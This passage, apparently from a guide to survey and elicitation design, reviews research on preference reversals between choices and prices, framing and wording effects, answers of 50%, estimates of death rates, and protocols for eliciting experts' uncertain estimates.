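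"Overpricing" here means only that the price is too high to fit the person's choices. As Slovic points out, the choice is not necessarily the true preference. The result still helps a designer locate the problem, because most of the disagreement appears when people move from choosing to pricing. A later study, *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, supports this conclusion with a very general model in which preferences vary at random. Its experiments also found high regularity among choices and among valuations, although the two kinds of task seemed to involve very different mental processes.

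### Answers in dollars give dollars more weight

In *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990) proposed scale compatibility as the main reason people overprice long shots in particular, and first tested it on a task unrelated to gambling. They gave 77 Stanford students two facts about each of twelve large American companies: its market value in 1986, in billions of dollars, and its rank among the top 100 companies by profits in 1987. Half the students predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and the other half predicted its rank by market value. Both groups had the same facts and were predicting the same thing, so they should have put the companies in the same order.

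To find how much each fact counted, the researchers fitted the average predictions with a weighted sum of the two facts, after putting both on a common scale:

prediction = a × (1986 market value) + b × (1987 profit rank)

The relative weight of the market value is then a/(a + b). It was .64 among students who answered in dollars and .32 among those who answered in ranks, so market value had twice the relative weight when the answer was also in dollars. This changed how students ordered some companies. Chevron had the higher market value in 1986, and Dow Chemical had the better profit rank. Students answering in dollars put Chevron ahead, at $21.3 billion against $20.5 billion, while those answering in ranks put Dow ahead, in 26th place against 30th.

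The students were predicting something with a correct answer, not expressing preferences, and there was a $75 prize for the most accurate set of predictions. So the effect can distort factual estimates as well as prices, and it does not depend on people being unsure what they want.

In a second study, 258 people predicted how ten students would do in a history course. They saw each student's letter grade in one earlier course and class rank in another. The grade had a relative weight of .51 when they predicted a grade and .40 when they predicted a rank, a smaller effect in the same direction. Anchoring could explain part of it, if people start from the figure in the same units as their prediction and adjust too little for the other one. But a weaker version of the effect appeared when people only chose which of two students would do better, so they had no number to adjust. People asked who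 would get the higher grade picked the student with the better earlier grade 56% of the time, compared with 49% when the question was about class rank.

Applied to gambles, scale compatibility means that prizes should count for more in prices than in choices. Tversky and his co-authors expressed this in a simple model. A bet that offers a probability P of winning X dollars has the value

P × X^α in a choice, and P × X^β in pricing,

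where the exponents α and β measure how much the prize counts. They estimated both exponents separately for 179 people, and β was larger for 87% of them. The sure amount with the same value as the bet is X × P^(1/α) in a choice and X × P^(1/β) in pricing.

The two bets in Tversky's example illustrate the model, with invented exponents of 0.8 for choice and 1.2 for pricing. In a choice, the 8/9 chance of $4 is worth as much as a sure $3.45, and the 1/9 chance of $40 as much as $2.57, so the person takes the safer bet. In pricing, the value of the safer bet rises only to $3.63, but that of the long shot rises to $6.41. The safer bet's value changes little because a probability close to 1 stays close to 1 with either exponent. The model explains why the long shot's value is distorted more, even though people weight the prizes of both bets in the same way.

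If dollars cause the overpricing, removing them from the prizes should reduce it. Slovic and colleagues compared bets for money with bets for prizes such as a weekend on the Oregon coast or a week in Hawaii. Reversals fell from 41% with money prizes to 24% with the others. The choices hardly changed, with 63% favouring the safer bet for money prizes and 66% for the others, but the share of cases in which people priced the safer bet higher rose from 33% to 54%. Some reversals remained, perhaps because people can still work out roughly what a holiday costs.

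Reversals also occur without any risk. In another study, people compared a smaller, earlier payment with a larger, later one, such as $1,600 in a year and a half with $2,500 in five years. They chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but priced it higher only 25% of the time. A new group of 184 students then rated the attractiveness of each payment from 0 to 20, again judging one option at a time. The ratings favoured the earlier payment in 76% of cases, and only 11% of answers showed a reversal between choice and rating. The reversals between choice and price therefore do not seem to arise because people price options one at a time but compare them when choosing.

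### Choices favour the attribute that matters most

Scale compatibility explains why people give more weight to amounts of money when they set prices, but choices have their own bias. In a 1988 study by Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic, people considered two road-safety programmes. Programme X would save more lives than programme Y, but at a higher cost per life saved. When people simply chose between them, 67% chose X.

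Other groups saw the same problem with one of its four figures missing, and filled in a value that would make the programmes equally attractive, a response mode called *matching*. Each answer implies a choice between the programmes. Suppose someone answers that X would be as good as Y if it cost $40 million. If X actually costs $55 million, that is more than it is worth to that person, who should therefore choose Y. Only 4% of the choices inferred in this way favoured X. A transport department could report a two-thirds majority for X or near-unanimous support for Y, depending on how it asked.

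This is the *prominence effect*, in which the more important attribute gets more weight in choice than in matching. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic suggested that people who have to choose often take the option that is better on the most important attribute. This is easier than working out a trade-off, and easier to justify to others. Matching forces people to decide how many millions of dollars a certain number of lives is worth. Some of the groups filled in a number of casualties instead of a cost, so answering in dollars cannot explain the whole gap.

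The same account fits the conflict between cleaner air and consumer goods. Julie Irwin, Slovic and others had people compare better air quality with an upgraded computer, and 41% chose the air but put a higher price on the computer. There are nobler reasons for choosing clean air, but people have a much clearer idea of what a computer should cost. Neither answer is obviously a mistake, but people may neglect the cost when they choose, and the prices they give may reflect what computers sell for more than what people care about.

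To see how the two effects combine, Slovic and colleagues asked 200 people about twelve pairs of bets. Six pairs had small prizes, and the other six had prizes 25 times as large. Everyone chose between the bets in each pair and priced each bet. They also matched the bets, filling in either a missing chance of winning or a missing prize. The table gives the share of answers that favoured the safer bet.

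| Response mode | Small prizes | Large prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | 71% | 80% |
| Matching on the chance of winning | 72% | 74% |
| Matching on the prize | 50% | 48% |
| Price | 29% | 56% |

Scale compatibility explains the difference between the two kinds of matching, since the tasks differ only in the unit of the answer. A choice has no units, so scale compatibility alone would put choice somewhere between them. But choices favoured the safer bet about as often as matching on the chance of winning did. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the chance of winning is the prominent attribute of a bet, so choices give it extra weight. The usual preference reversal would then have two causes, with compatibility raising the price of the long shot and prominence making the safer bet more attractive in a choice.

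Selart, Boe and Gärling (1999), in *Reasoning About Outcome Probabilities and Values in Preference Reversals*, had students evaluate medical treatments described by a benefit and the probability of getting it. Probability was the more important attribute, and it gained weight in both choices and ratings. In another experiment, the treatments differed in effectiveness and pain relief. Effectiveness counted 1.85 times as much as pain relief when students matched the treatments and 4.25 times as much when they rated them. These ratios are rough because each experiment had only 32 participants.

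Ratings therefore seem to share the bias of choices, though probably in a milder form, as the apartment study by Mellers, Weber and colleagues suggests.

### Noise and difficult comparisons

Two recent papers question whether reversals show that preferences change with how people are asked. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, point out that people's answers vary from one occasion to the next, and that choices may vary more than prices. Suppose a man values a lottery at $12 and can have $14 instead. He should take the $14. If his choices are erratic, he may do so only 60% of the time, and if his pricing is steadier, his price for the lottery may be below $14 on 90% of occasions. A researcher would see a gap of 30 percentage points between the two methods, although the man's preference never changed.

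But random variation cannot explain every gap. If errors upwards and downwards are equally likely, a person with a stable preference must favour the safer option either more than half the time in both choices and valuations, or less than half the time in both. With further assumptions about how people differ, the same rule holds for a whole group. O'Donoghue and colleagues applied it to 323 earlier experiments. In 72% of them, people favoured the safer option more often in choices than in valuations. The usual test, which requires the two shares to be equal, rejected stable preferences in 67%, while the same-side-of-50% rule rejected them in only 20%.

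By this rule, the casino totals are right at the limit of what stable preferences allow. About half of the choices and 12% of the prices favoured the safer bet, which could happen if the choices were nearly random. The pair with the 8/9 chance of $4 is harder to explain this way, because 71% chose the safer bet and at most 33% priced it higher.

The test is lenient, however, because it uses only group totals. O'Donoghue and colleagues also had data from two studies in which the same people made choices and gave valuations. When they linked each person's answers and assumed that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 sets of experiments. But choices were more cautious than valuations in only about half the sets, and less cautious in the rest. Choices tended to be more cautious when people compared a sure amount with a lottery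 that had two possible outcomes, as in the classic experiments, while valuations tended to be more cautious when there were three possible outcomes. The normal distribution may be a poor assumption for these data, since the valuations were noticeably skewed. Still, a designer should not assume that prices always make people look more willing to take risks, or correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

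Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, also assume stable preferences, but they trace the reversals to the difficulty of comparing some options with money. In their experiments, people state a price by marking where on a list of sure amounts they would switch between the bet and the money. Those who cannot tell where a bet belongs on the list tend to switch towards the middle. For example, a 19% chance of $23.50 and a 94% chance of $4.75 both have an expected value of about $4.47. A list for the long shot runs from zero to $23.50, so its middle is $11.75, far above the expected value. The safer bet is easy to place because it is almost like a sure payment, and the middle of its list is only about $2.38.

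If this is right, a different unit should make the long shot the easier bet to value. In Shubatt and Yang's experiment with 151 people, some priced bets in money and others stated what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each bet. In direct choices, people favoured the safer bets, but average money prices were higher for the long shots. When people answered in chances of winning $24, they again valued the safer bets more highly. An experiment on delayed payments, with 152 people, showed the same pattern when participants answered in days of delay instead of dollars.

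Scale compatibility also predicts these results, since people should give more weight to probabilities when they answer in probabilities. How unsure people felt is better evidence for Shubatt and Yang's account. Participants were 56% more uncertain about long shots than about safer bets when they answered in money, and 16% less uncertain when they answered in probabilities. However, difficulty in comparing bets with money cannot explain why students reordered companies when they predicted ranks.

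Under both accounts, the designer can test a question by changing the unit of the answer and seeing whether the ranking changes. The new unit will have biases too. In a further experiment with 302 people, Shubatt and Yang found that money prices made small chances of winning look too valuable and large ones not valuable enough, while answers in probabilities produced the opposite pattern.

### Picking a response mode and a check on it

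Sometimes there is no single real decision for the response mode to match, as when an adviser wants to know what would be good for a client or several agencies will use the same survey. The designer then has no strong reason to trust one mode over the others and should use at least two.

A second response mode is useful even when the decision is clear. A choice between a lottery and $14 shows only whether the lottery is worth more or less than $14, while a price gives an amount. Assuming stable preferences, O'Donoghue and colleagues estimated that choices were roughly twice as variable as valuations. They still recommend collecting both, ideally from the same people, because comparing each person's answers reveals inconsistencies that group totals can hide.

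People who both choose between options and price them may remember which option they chose and price it higher to be consistent, so agreement between the two answers may partly reflect memory. Putting other questions between the two tasks helps, as does giving a separate random group only one of the tasks. If choices and prices still disagree, the researcher should report both results and say which attribute gained weight in each. An average of the two would not predict what people will choose or what they will pay.

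| Response mode | What it over-weights compared with other modes | When it suits | What a second mode would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | The most important attribute, such as lives saved or the chance of winning | People will really pick one option, as in a vote or a shop | A price or a match shows how much people would give up for the option they chose |
| Price | Amounts of money in the description, which often favours long shots and large, late payments | The real decision is a bid, a fee or a sum in damages | A choice shows whether people would take the option they priced higher |
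| Rating | The most important attribute, probably less than in a choice | The researcher has to screen many options, and nobody has to pay or give anything up yet | A choice shows which of two highly rated options people would take, and a price shows whether they would pay for it |
| Matching on money | The money attribute | The aim is to find a payment or budget that makes two options equally good | Matching on another attribute shows how far the ranking depends on the unit |
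| Matching on probability | The chance of success | The aim is to find how much risk people will accept for a given benefit | Matching on the size of the benefit shows whether people still prefer the safer option |

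## Asking what people know and how likely things are

Researchers can check beliefs about facts more easily than preferences. When someone's choices conflict with the prices they state, researchers cannot look up the true preference to see which is wrong. But if people estimate how many patients die of a disease, researchers can use public health statistics to see roughly how far off the estimates are, and compare the errors that different questions produce.

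The probability of a single event needs another kind of check. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain is not necessarily wrong if it rains. But over many days with that forecast, it should rain on about 30% of them. A person whose probabilities match the frequencies in this way is *well calibrated*.

### Four questions about the same death rate

Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983), in *Judged Lethality*, asked 158 people about 20 causes of death, from dental problems to cancer. The lethality of a condition is the share of affected people who die of it. Each person answered one of four versions of the question, which for influenza ran roughly as follows:

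- **Death rate:** Of every 100,000 people who have influenza in a normal year, how many die of it?
- **Number died:** Last year 80,000,000 people had influenza. How many died of it?
- **Survival rate:** For each person who dies of influenza, how many have it and survive the year?
- **Number survived:** Influenza kills 5,000 people in a normal year. How many have it and survive?

Anyone who knows the lethality of influenza can answer all four with some arithmetic. To compare the groups, the researchers converted every answer into deaths per 100,000 people affected:

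number died: 100,000 × deaths / people affected

survival rate: 100,000 / (1 + survivors per death)

number survived: 100,000 × deaths / (deaths + survivors)

The 1 in the second formula stands for the person who died. If nine people survive for each death, one in ten dies, which is 10,000 per 100,000.

The table gives the geometric mean of the converted answers for three of the causes. Geometric means limit the influence of a few very large answers.

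| Cause | Death rate | Number died | Survival rate | Number survived | Health statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 393 | 6 | 26 | 511 | 6 |
| Diabetes | 487 | 101 | 52 | 5,666 | 800 |
| Heart attacks | 13,011 | 3,666 | 131 | 27,477 | 16,250 |

The highest average estimate for heart attacks is about 210 times the lowest. The survival-rate group's answers imply that about one heart attack in 760 is fatal, whereas the statistics gave about one in six. A health department would conclude that the public exaggerates the danger of influenza 85-fold if it used only the "number survived" question, but that the public knows the danger exactly if it used only the "number died" question.

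Fischhoff and MacGregor measured accuracy with an *error factor*, which is the estimate divided by the true rate, or the true rate divided by the estimate, whichever is larger. An estimate that is half or twice the true rate therefore scores 2.

| Measure | Death rate | Number died | Survival rate | Number survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median ratio of group estimate to true rate | 1.86 | 1.08 | 0.18 | 3.48 |
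| Median error factor of group estimates | 3.26 | 2.64 | 5.63 | 3.48 |
| Average error factor of individual answers | 10.9 | 10.2 | 33.2 | 12.5 |

The "number died" question did best, with almost no overall bias. But individual answers were wrong by a factor of about ten, and the group looked accurate only because high and low estimates cancelled out.

The four groups agreed much more closely on which conditions are deadlier. Their rankings correlated with one another at .72 to .83, and each group's ranking correlated with the official one at .82 or more. In the study of 34 causes of death, people also agreed on the order, while their dollar figures depended on the standard the researchers set. But a question's format can change the order, as scale compatibility did when students predicted the market values of companies. A ranking is usually more reliable than the numbers behind it, so a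 designer who needs only a ranking should probably ask only for that.

None of the obvious explanations fits all four groups. If thinking about survivors made a disease seem less deadly, both survivor questions should have produced low estimates, but one produced the lowest and the other the highest. People may avoid very large numbers, which would explain the "number survived" group, since the correct answer for influenza was about 80 million. But this would not explain why the death-rate and survival-rate groups erred in opposite directions, because their correct answers were of similar size. The extra facts in two of the questions may also have changed what people had in mind. For example, someone who reads that 80 million people had influenza may think of a bad cold. Errors in the official statistics could not explain the differences between groups, though they could make any one group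 look more or less accurate than it was.

In every format, estimates of lethality varied less than the true rates. In the "number died" group, a tenfold difference between two true rates became roughly a sixfold difference in the estimates. *Judged frequency of lethal events*, an earlier study by Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues, similarly found that when people estimate how often various causes kill, they overestimate small frequencies and underestimate large ones.

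### Learning the right answer

Fischhoff and MacGregor tested what people could learn in a second experiment, with 234 people and ten of the causes. After giving their estimates, participants saw the true values, in the same form as the question they had answered, and marked each estimate as too high or too low. About an hour later, after unrelated tasks, they had to recall the true values in a surprise test. They remembered only 17% of them exactly, but in every group the typical error was smaller than in the first estimates.

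The survival-rate group improved most. Its median error factor fell from 10.5 to 2.6, while the other three groups ended between 2.3 and 2.6. But when 87 new participants ranked four ways of describing how deadly hepatitis is, they found both descriptions based on deaths more natural than either one based on survivors.

A form that is bad for finding out what people know may therefore be good for teaching them. Fischhoff and MacGregor suggested asking for lethality directly but presenting new information as survival rates. Their evidence is limited, since it covers memory over only one hour. They also left open whether someone who has learned the number of survivors per death can use it to answer a question about death rates. For a questionnaire that first informs people and then tests them, the cautious course is to test in the form used for teaching and add one question in another form.

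### What an answer of 50% can mean

Surveys that ask for probabilities often get too many answers of exactly 50%. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, examined this "blip" in answers about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. They concluded that some people write 50 because they are thinking of the phrase "fifty-fifty", which in everyday speech can mean having no idea. In their two studies, the blip appeared when people had to supply a number and disappeared when they used a scale with the options written out.

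People who answer 50% because they have no idea can badly distort an average. Suppose that 80 of 100 people put a risk at 5%, and the other 20 have no idea and write 50%. The average is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 14%, almost three times what the people with an opinion believe. Deleting every 50% answer would be wrong, because some people mean it. A woman of 65, for example, may have good grounds for thinking she has an even chance of living to 85.

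The simplest way to find out whether an answer of 50% is an estimate or means the person is unsure is to ask. In the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, when people under 65 give a 50% chance of living to 75, the interviewer asks whether they think living to 75 and dying before then are about equally likely or are "just unsure about the chances" (HRS, 2020). The analyst can then treat those who are unsure as having given no estimate.

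There is evidence that asking people whether they know can help separate real estimates from answers that mean "don't know". Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years and to say whether each answer was a good estimate or whether they did not know. People were more likely to say they did not know when they had answered 50% than when they had given another answer. The probabilities they explained this way were also less strongly related to age, illness and visits to specialists, which ought to affect someone's chances of survival.

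But asking only the people who answer 50 misses others who are guessing. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, looked for answers that contradict what the same person has just said. In a survey of Americans between 1999 and 2001, respondents gave the lowest and highest values that $1,000 invested in a mutual fund could have a year later, and then the chance that it would be worth more than certain amounts. Someone who says the value will lie between $600 and $1,100 should be nearly certain that it will exceed $500. If that person answers 50%, Gouret counts the answer as empty.

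By this rule, at least 65% of the answers of 50 were empty, but these made up at most 70% of all the empty answers Gouret could identify. The rest were mostly round numbers such as 20 or 40, which researchers usually take at face value. The rule is strict, because it can count an answer as empty when the person has a view about the stock market but handles percentages badly. This may not matter much to an analyst who needs usable probabilities.

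In *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019) asked people follow-up questions whatever number they had given. Older Americans first stated their chance of developing dementia as a single percentage, then said whether the number was exact or rounded. Those who had rounded could replace it with an exact number or a range. Nearly half had only a range in mind, typically 20 percentage points wide. Answers of 0, 50 and 100 were not associated with greater imprecision. This does not fit easily with the idea that an answer of 50 is a special sign of ignorance, although a person who gives a range of 40 to 60 differs from one who has no idea at all. Many of the ranges did not contain the person's first answer.

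People can also switch to answering 50% partway through a questionnaire. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) found that clues carrying no information led some participants to revise their stated belief to exactly 50%, even when their earlier answer was far from it. Random noise cannot explain this, but the experiments did not measure how unsure people felt, so the cause remains unknown. A designer who adds background facts between two probability questions should check whether answers of 50% become more common after the facts.

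Changing the scale is another remedy. In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) randomly gave members of a representative Dutch sample either an open question or one of two versions of a line running from 0% to 100%. Both lines reduced answers of 50%, 0% and 100%, especially among people who were less comfortable with numbers. Where the formats differed in how well the answers matched people's health and behaviour, the lines seemed to do slightly better. This check matters because a respondent with no idea can click anywhere on a line, so the reduction alone would prove little. Respondents liked the plain line best.

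Explaining what a percentage means also helps. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents that 50% means an event is as likely to happen as not. This explanation takes only one sentence, but it cannot help people who have no estimate to give, so a designer should combine it with a visible scale, a "don't know" option and a follow-up question about how sure people are.

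### Asking an expert for an uncertain quantity

Sometimes nobody has the data, and the best source is an expert. Suppose a city council wants to know how many people with asthma will need hospital treatment after a power station cuts its smoke. A single number from a lung specialist wouldn't show how unsure she is, so the council needs a distribution, a range of possible values with a probability for each part of it.

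The first step is *a definition that someone could check*. "People who need treatment" leaves open which hospitals count, which year the council means, and whether a patient who returns twice counts once or twice. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Stael von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) gives a *clairvoyance test*, which a question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it with a single number without asking what it means. "Emergency admissions with asthma as the main diagnosis at the city's two hospitals in 2029, counting every admission" comes much closer to passing. This step needs no experiment to justify it, because nobody can score an estimate of something undefined.

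The definition also has to specify a unit, and the lethality results are a reason to choose it carefully. In a case study in *Characterising Uncertainty in Expert Assessments*, the expert could choose among three units. In *Use of expert elicitation in the field of occupational hygiene*, experts estimated workers' exposure to chemicals both as a concentration and as a percentage of the legal limit. Answering twice takes longer, but it shows whether an expert's two estimates agree.

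The lowest and highest plausible numbers come next, before the central figure. If the specialist starts with a best guess of 400 admissions, she may stretch it a little in each direction and say 350 to 450. If she starts with the bounds, she has to think about a mild winter or a flu epidemic before she commits to a central figure. Gouret cites two reasons from earlier researchers for this order: it reduces overconfidence about the central value and makes people less likely to anchor on numbers in the later questions.

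Current protocols differ in the details:

| Protocol | First | Then | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Characterising Uncertainty in Expert Assessments* | Absolute minimum and maximum | Realistic bounds, and how sure the expert is of them | Most plausible value |
| *Use of expert elicitation in the field of occupational hygiene* | Lowest value that would not surprise the expert | Highest value that would not surprise the expert | Most common value |
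| European plant-health opinion | Range with a 98% chance of containing the true value | Median | Range with a 50% chance of containing it |

The last row comes from *Update of the Scientific Opinion on the risks to plant health*, which is about a bacterium that attacks olive trees and other crops. Its experts had to agree on the outer range before judging anything else.

Asking for the bounds first is popular, but that is weak evidence that this order works. *Characterising Uncertainty in Expert Assessments* adopted it on the recommendation of others, and a protocol in which every expert answers in the same order cannot show whether another order would work better. The occupational-hygiene study compared its experts' estimates with measured exposures, which tests the whole procedure but not the effect of the order. Still, asking for the bounds first takes no extra effort, so there is little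 reason to avoid it.

The evidence that experts' ranges are too narrow is stronger. *Health Opportunity Costs*, an elicitation study with clinicians and policy experts, describes the tendency as clear. It used ranges meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true value, because these typically show less overconfidence. Events that would happen only once in a hundred years are hard to judge, which is a reason to treat the outer limits in the plant-health protocol mainly as an aid to thinking.

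*Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* distinguishes a three-step format from a four-step one. In the three-step format, experts give a best estimate and two bounds, usually at probabilities set by the researcher. In the four-step format, they choose their own bounds and also state how sure they are that the truth lies between them. The analyst then has to convert different experts' ranges to the same confidence level. If an expert's best estimate is 400 and she is 60% sure of 300 to 500, a simple rule for reaching 80% is to multiply the distance on each side by 80/60, which gives about 267 to 533. The rule is crude, but without some adjustment the analyst would be treating a 90% range and a 60% range as equivalent.

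*Reasons* make an estimate easier to check and can also improve it. The plant-health experts summarised their reasoning after agreeing on the outer range and again after agreeing on the central values, so that a reader who disputes a figure can see which assumption to question. In 1980 Asher Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people answering general-knowledge questions became better calibrated when they wrote down a reason why their answer might be wrong, but not when they wrote down a supporting reason. The participants were ordinary people choosing between two answers, so applying the result to experts estimating quantities is an inference. An interviewer can still prompt an expert for reasons the estimate might be wrong by asking, "Suppose the number turns out to be 700. What happened?"

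*Feedback* can show experts what their answers imply. Suppose the specialist says that the number of admissions is equally likely to fall above or below 400, and that it has a 50% chance of falling between 350 and 470, with the rest split evenly. Her answers create four equally likely ranges: below 350, 350 to 400, 400 to 470, and above 470. If she would rather bet on one of these than on another, her numbers do not yet match her beliefs. Stael von Holstein and Matheson end their interview with such a check, which they call verifying, and the plant-health experts reviewed the final curve before accepting it. These checks catch slips and inconsistencies, but they can miss beliefs that are consistent and wrong.

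Feedback about the truth is harder to provide, because people consult experts when the truth is not yet known. *Expert Status and Performance* describes a workaround in which experts also answer five to ten factual questions from their own field and researchers compare the answers with the facts. So few questions can expose only gross overconfidence. Even a perfectly calibrated expert who gives ten 80% ranges will capture the truth in six or fewer of them about one time in eight. The lethality experiment shows that people remember something of the corrections they receive, but it tested them only on the same questions. Researchers can also pay experts by rules that reward honest probabilities, but the experts then have one more thing to understand.

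### Experts who gave different dates for similar events

Wording affects experts' answers too. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some of them, chosen at random, estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should not be later than the first.

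The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. The forecasts are out of date, but the gap still matters to questionnaire designers. Respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, so a difference this large must come mainly from the questions. The word "occupation" may make people think of a whole surgeon or teacher, with everything that makes them hard to replace, while "task" suggests something small and mechanical. The occupation group had also just considered particular jobs, which may account for part of the gap.

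Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the answer. They asked some researchers for the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and others for its probability by certain fixed years. Someone who names 2050 as the year for 50% should also answer 50% when asked about 2050, but people who were given fixed years made later forecasts. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* likewise gave each respondent one of these two forms. Asking for a year has the small advantage that nobody can answer "50" to mean "I don't know", although they can still guess.

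A designer who has to forecast something should therefore randomly assign respondents to differently worded versions of the question. The designer should then report each version's result separately, along with its wording, as with conflicting choices and prices.

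## Wording questions without favouring an answer

When a survey asked AI researchers about "occupations" instead of "tasks", their combined forecast moved by 69 years, although neither word praises or condemns anything. A designer who only removes slanted adjectives will therefore miss many of the ways wording favours an answer. The right fix depends on how the wording affects answers. Wording may change the starting point from which people measure an outcome, change what the question means, suggest which answers are normal, or make people want to please the researcher.

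Several of these effects are large and reliable. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated four of the classic experiments as part of a larger project with 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 of them from the United States. The table gives the size of each effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. If answers to a yes-or-no question split evenly overall, a *d* of 0.5 means that roughly 62% of one group and 38% of the other answered "yes".

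| What differed between the groups | Original *d* | Replication *d* | Samples with a significant effect in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes described as gains or losses | 1.13 | 0.60 | 86% |
| "Forbid" or "allow" | 0.46 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Low or high range of answer categories | 0.50 | 0.49 | 67% |
| Order of two related questions | 0.16 | 0.30 | 36% |

The figures for "forbid" and "allow" come from a correction that Klein and colleagues published in 2019, after they found an error in their code that had made the effect look much larger.

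### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known framing effect comes from a problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Tversky and Kahneman (1980), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Rationality of Choice*, gave it to two groups of more than 150 students each. In the first group, 76% chose to save 200 people for certain rather than take a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The second group chose between the same programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 13% of this group took the certain option.

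Tversky and Kahneman explain this by a changed *reference point*, the outcome that people treat as zero. "Saved" makes people start from 600 deaths and count upwards, while "die" makes them start from no deaths and count downwards. In both directions, each further life adds less to the value than the one before. A square root has this property, so it can serve as a simple illustration:

lives saved: √200 = 14.1 for certain, against 1/3 × √600 = 8.2 for the gamble

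lives lost: −√400 = −20 for certain, against 2/3 × −√600 = −16.3 for the gamble

The certain option is better in the first case and worse in the second. The full theory also gives losses more weight than gains and adjusts the probabilities, but the reversal does not depend on either.

The effect was about half as large in the replication as in the original experiment, but it varied no more between samples than chance would produce. However, it does depend on the options offered. Peters and Levin (2008), in *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, gave 108 students five problems of this type and asked how strongly they preferred the certain option or the gamble, on a scale from 1 to 7. In three problems, describing the outcomes as losses moved the average rating towards the gamble by 1.1 to 1.2 points. In the other two, where the gamble had the better average result, the shift was at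 most 0.4 points and could have been due to chance. People may rely less on the description when the numbers favour one option, though these two problems also used different stories.

The effect of wording also depended on students' skill with numbers. On a scale from −3 to +3, the less numerate students rated the certain option at 0.73 when it was worded as a gain and −0.54 when it was worded as a loss. The more numerate students rated it at 0.35 and −0.05, a difference too small to rule out chance. Peters and Levin suggest that numerate people are more likely to translate one description into the other for themselves.

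The designer can give every respondent both outcomes by writing "200 people will be saved and 400 will die". This also prevents a misreading, because someone told only that 200 people will be saved might take it to mean at least 200. If people making the real decision will see only the number saved or only the number who die, as on a medicine label, the designer should show each description to a random half of the sample.

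Wording can also make a risky outcome look certain. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, in which one in ten participants played for real money, 78% of one group preferred a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45. In a second group, only 42% preferred a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $45. A third group had a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, and had to choose in advance between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45 if they got there. Their overall chances matched the second group's, since 25% of 80% is 20%, but 74% chose the $30. A question about a decision in stages should therefore give the overall chance of each outcome as well as the chances at each stage.

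### When "not allow" does not mean "forbid"

In 1941 Donald Rugg reported an experiment in which some Americans were asked whether the United States should allow speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. In the first group, 62% said it should not allow them, but only 46% of the second group said it should forbid them. Not allowing speeches means forbidding them, so the two figures should have been about equal.

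Strack and Schwarz, in *Asking Questions*, attribute such gaps between "allow" and "forbid" questions to a change in meaning. They cite an experiment by Hippler and Schwarz, who found that many people would neither support an activity nor actively oppose it. These people answer "no" to both questions because they take "allow" to imply approval and "forbid" to imply active opposition. An analyst who had only one version of Rugg's question would not have known that a sizeable group wanted to do neither.

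Researchers can avoid favouring an answer by describing what would happen under each option and letting people choose. "Should the police be able to fine people for these speeches, or should there be no penalty?" is less open to personal interpretation than a question that asks whether to "allow" or "forbid" them. Measuring approval requires a separate question, since someone can oppose a penalty without liking the speeches.

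Small words can also imply assumptions. In experiments by Elizabeth Loftus, people who had watched a film of a car accident were more likely to report a broken headlight if the question referred to "the broken headlight", which implies that there was one, than if it referred to "a broken headlight". Strack and Schwarz report that this wording has little influence when it comes from a defence lawyer, whom people expect to be serving a client. Respondents usually trust a researcher more, so they may accept the assumption in "How worried are you about the damage from the new road?" A designer should first ask respondents whether they expect any damage.

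### What the answer categories suggest

In 1985, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked two groups of people how much television they watched each day. One group chose from categories ranging from half an hour or less to over two and a half hours, and the other from categories ranging from two and a half hours or less to over four and a half hours. The second group was more likely to report watching for over two and a half hours. People who do not keep count infer from the scale that the middle categories are normal, and place themselves relative to them. A replication found an effect of almost exactly the original size.

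Likewise, a household that thinks it is about as generous as most may tick the middle box on a question about money, whether that box means $20 or $200.

Answer categories can also change what people think the question is about. Strack and Schwarz describe a study in which people reported how often they felt "really irritated". Those whose categories covered rare events thought the question meant major annoyances, while those whose categories covered frequent events thought it meant minor ones. In another study, people rated their success in life on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the numbers ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose a point from 0 to 5. When they ran from −5 to +5, only 13% chose one of the matching points, from −5 to 0. People took "not at all successful" to mean a lack of outstanding achievements when it was labelled 0, but outright failure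 when it was labelled −5.

The simplest way to avoid suggesting an answer about hours, dollars or other quantities is to ask for a number and state the unit. For probabilities, a line from 0% to 100% works better than a blank box, which attracts too many answers of 50%. The line covers every possible answer, so its range doesn't hint at what is typical. On rating scales, negative numbers suit a range between opposites, such as opposition and support, while 0 to 10 suits different amounts of one thing.

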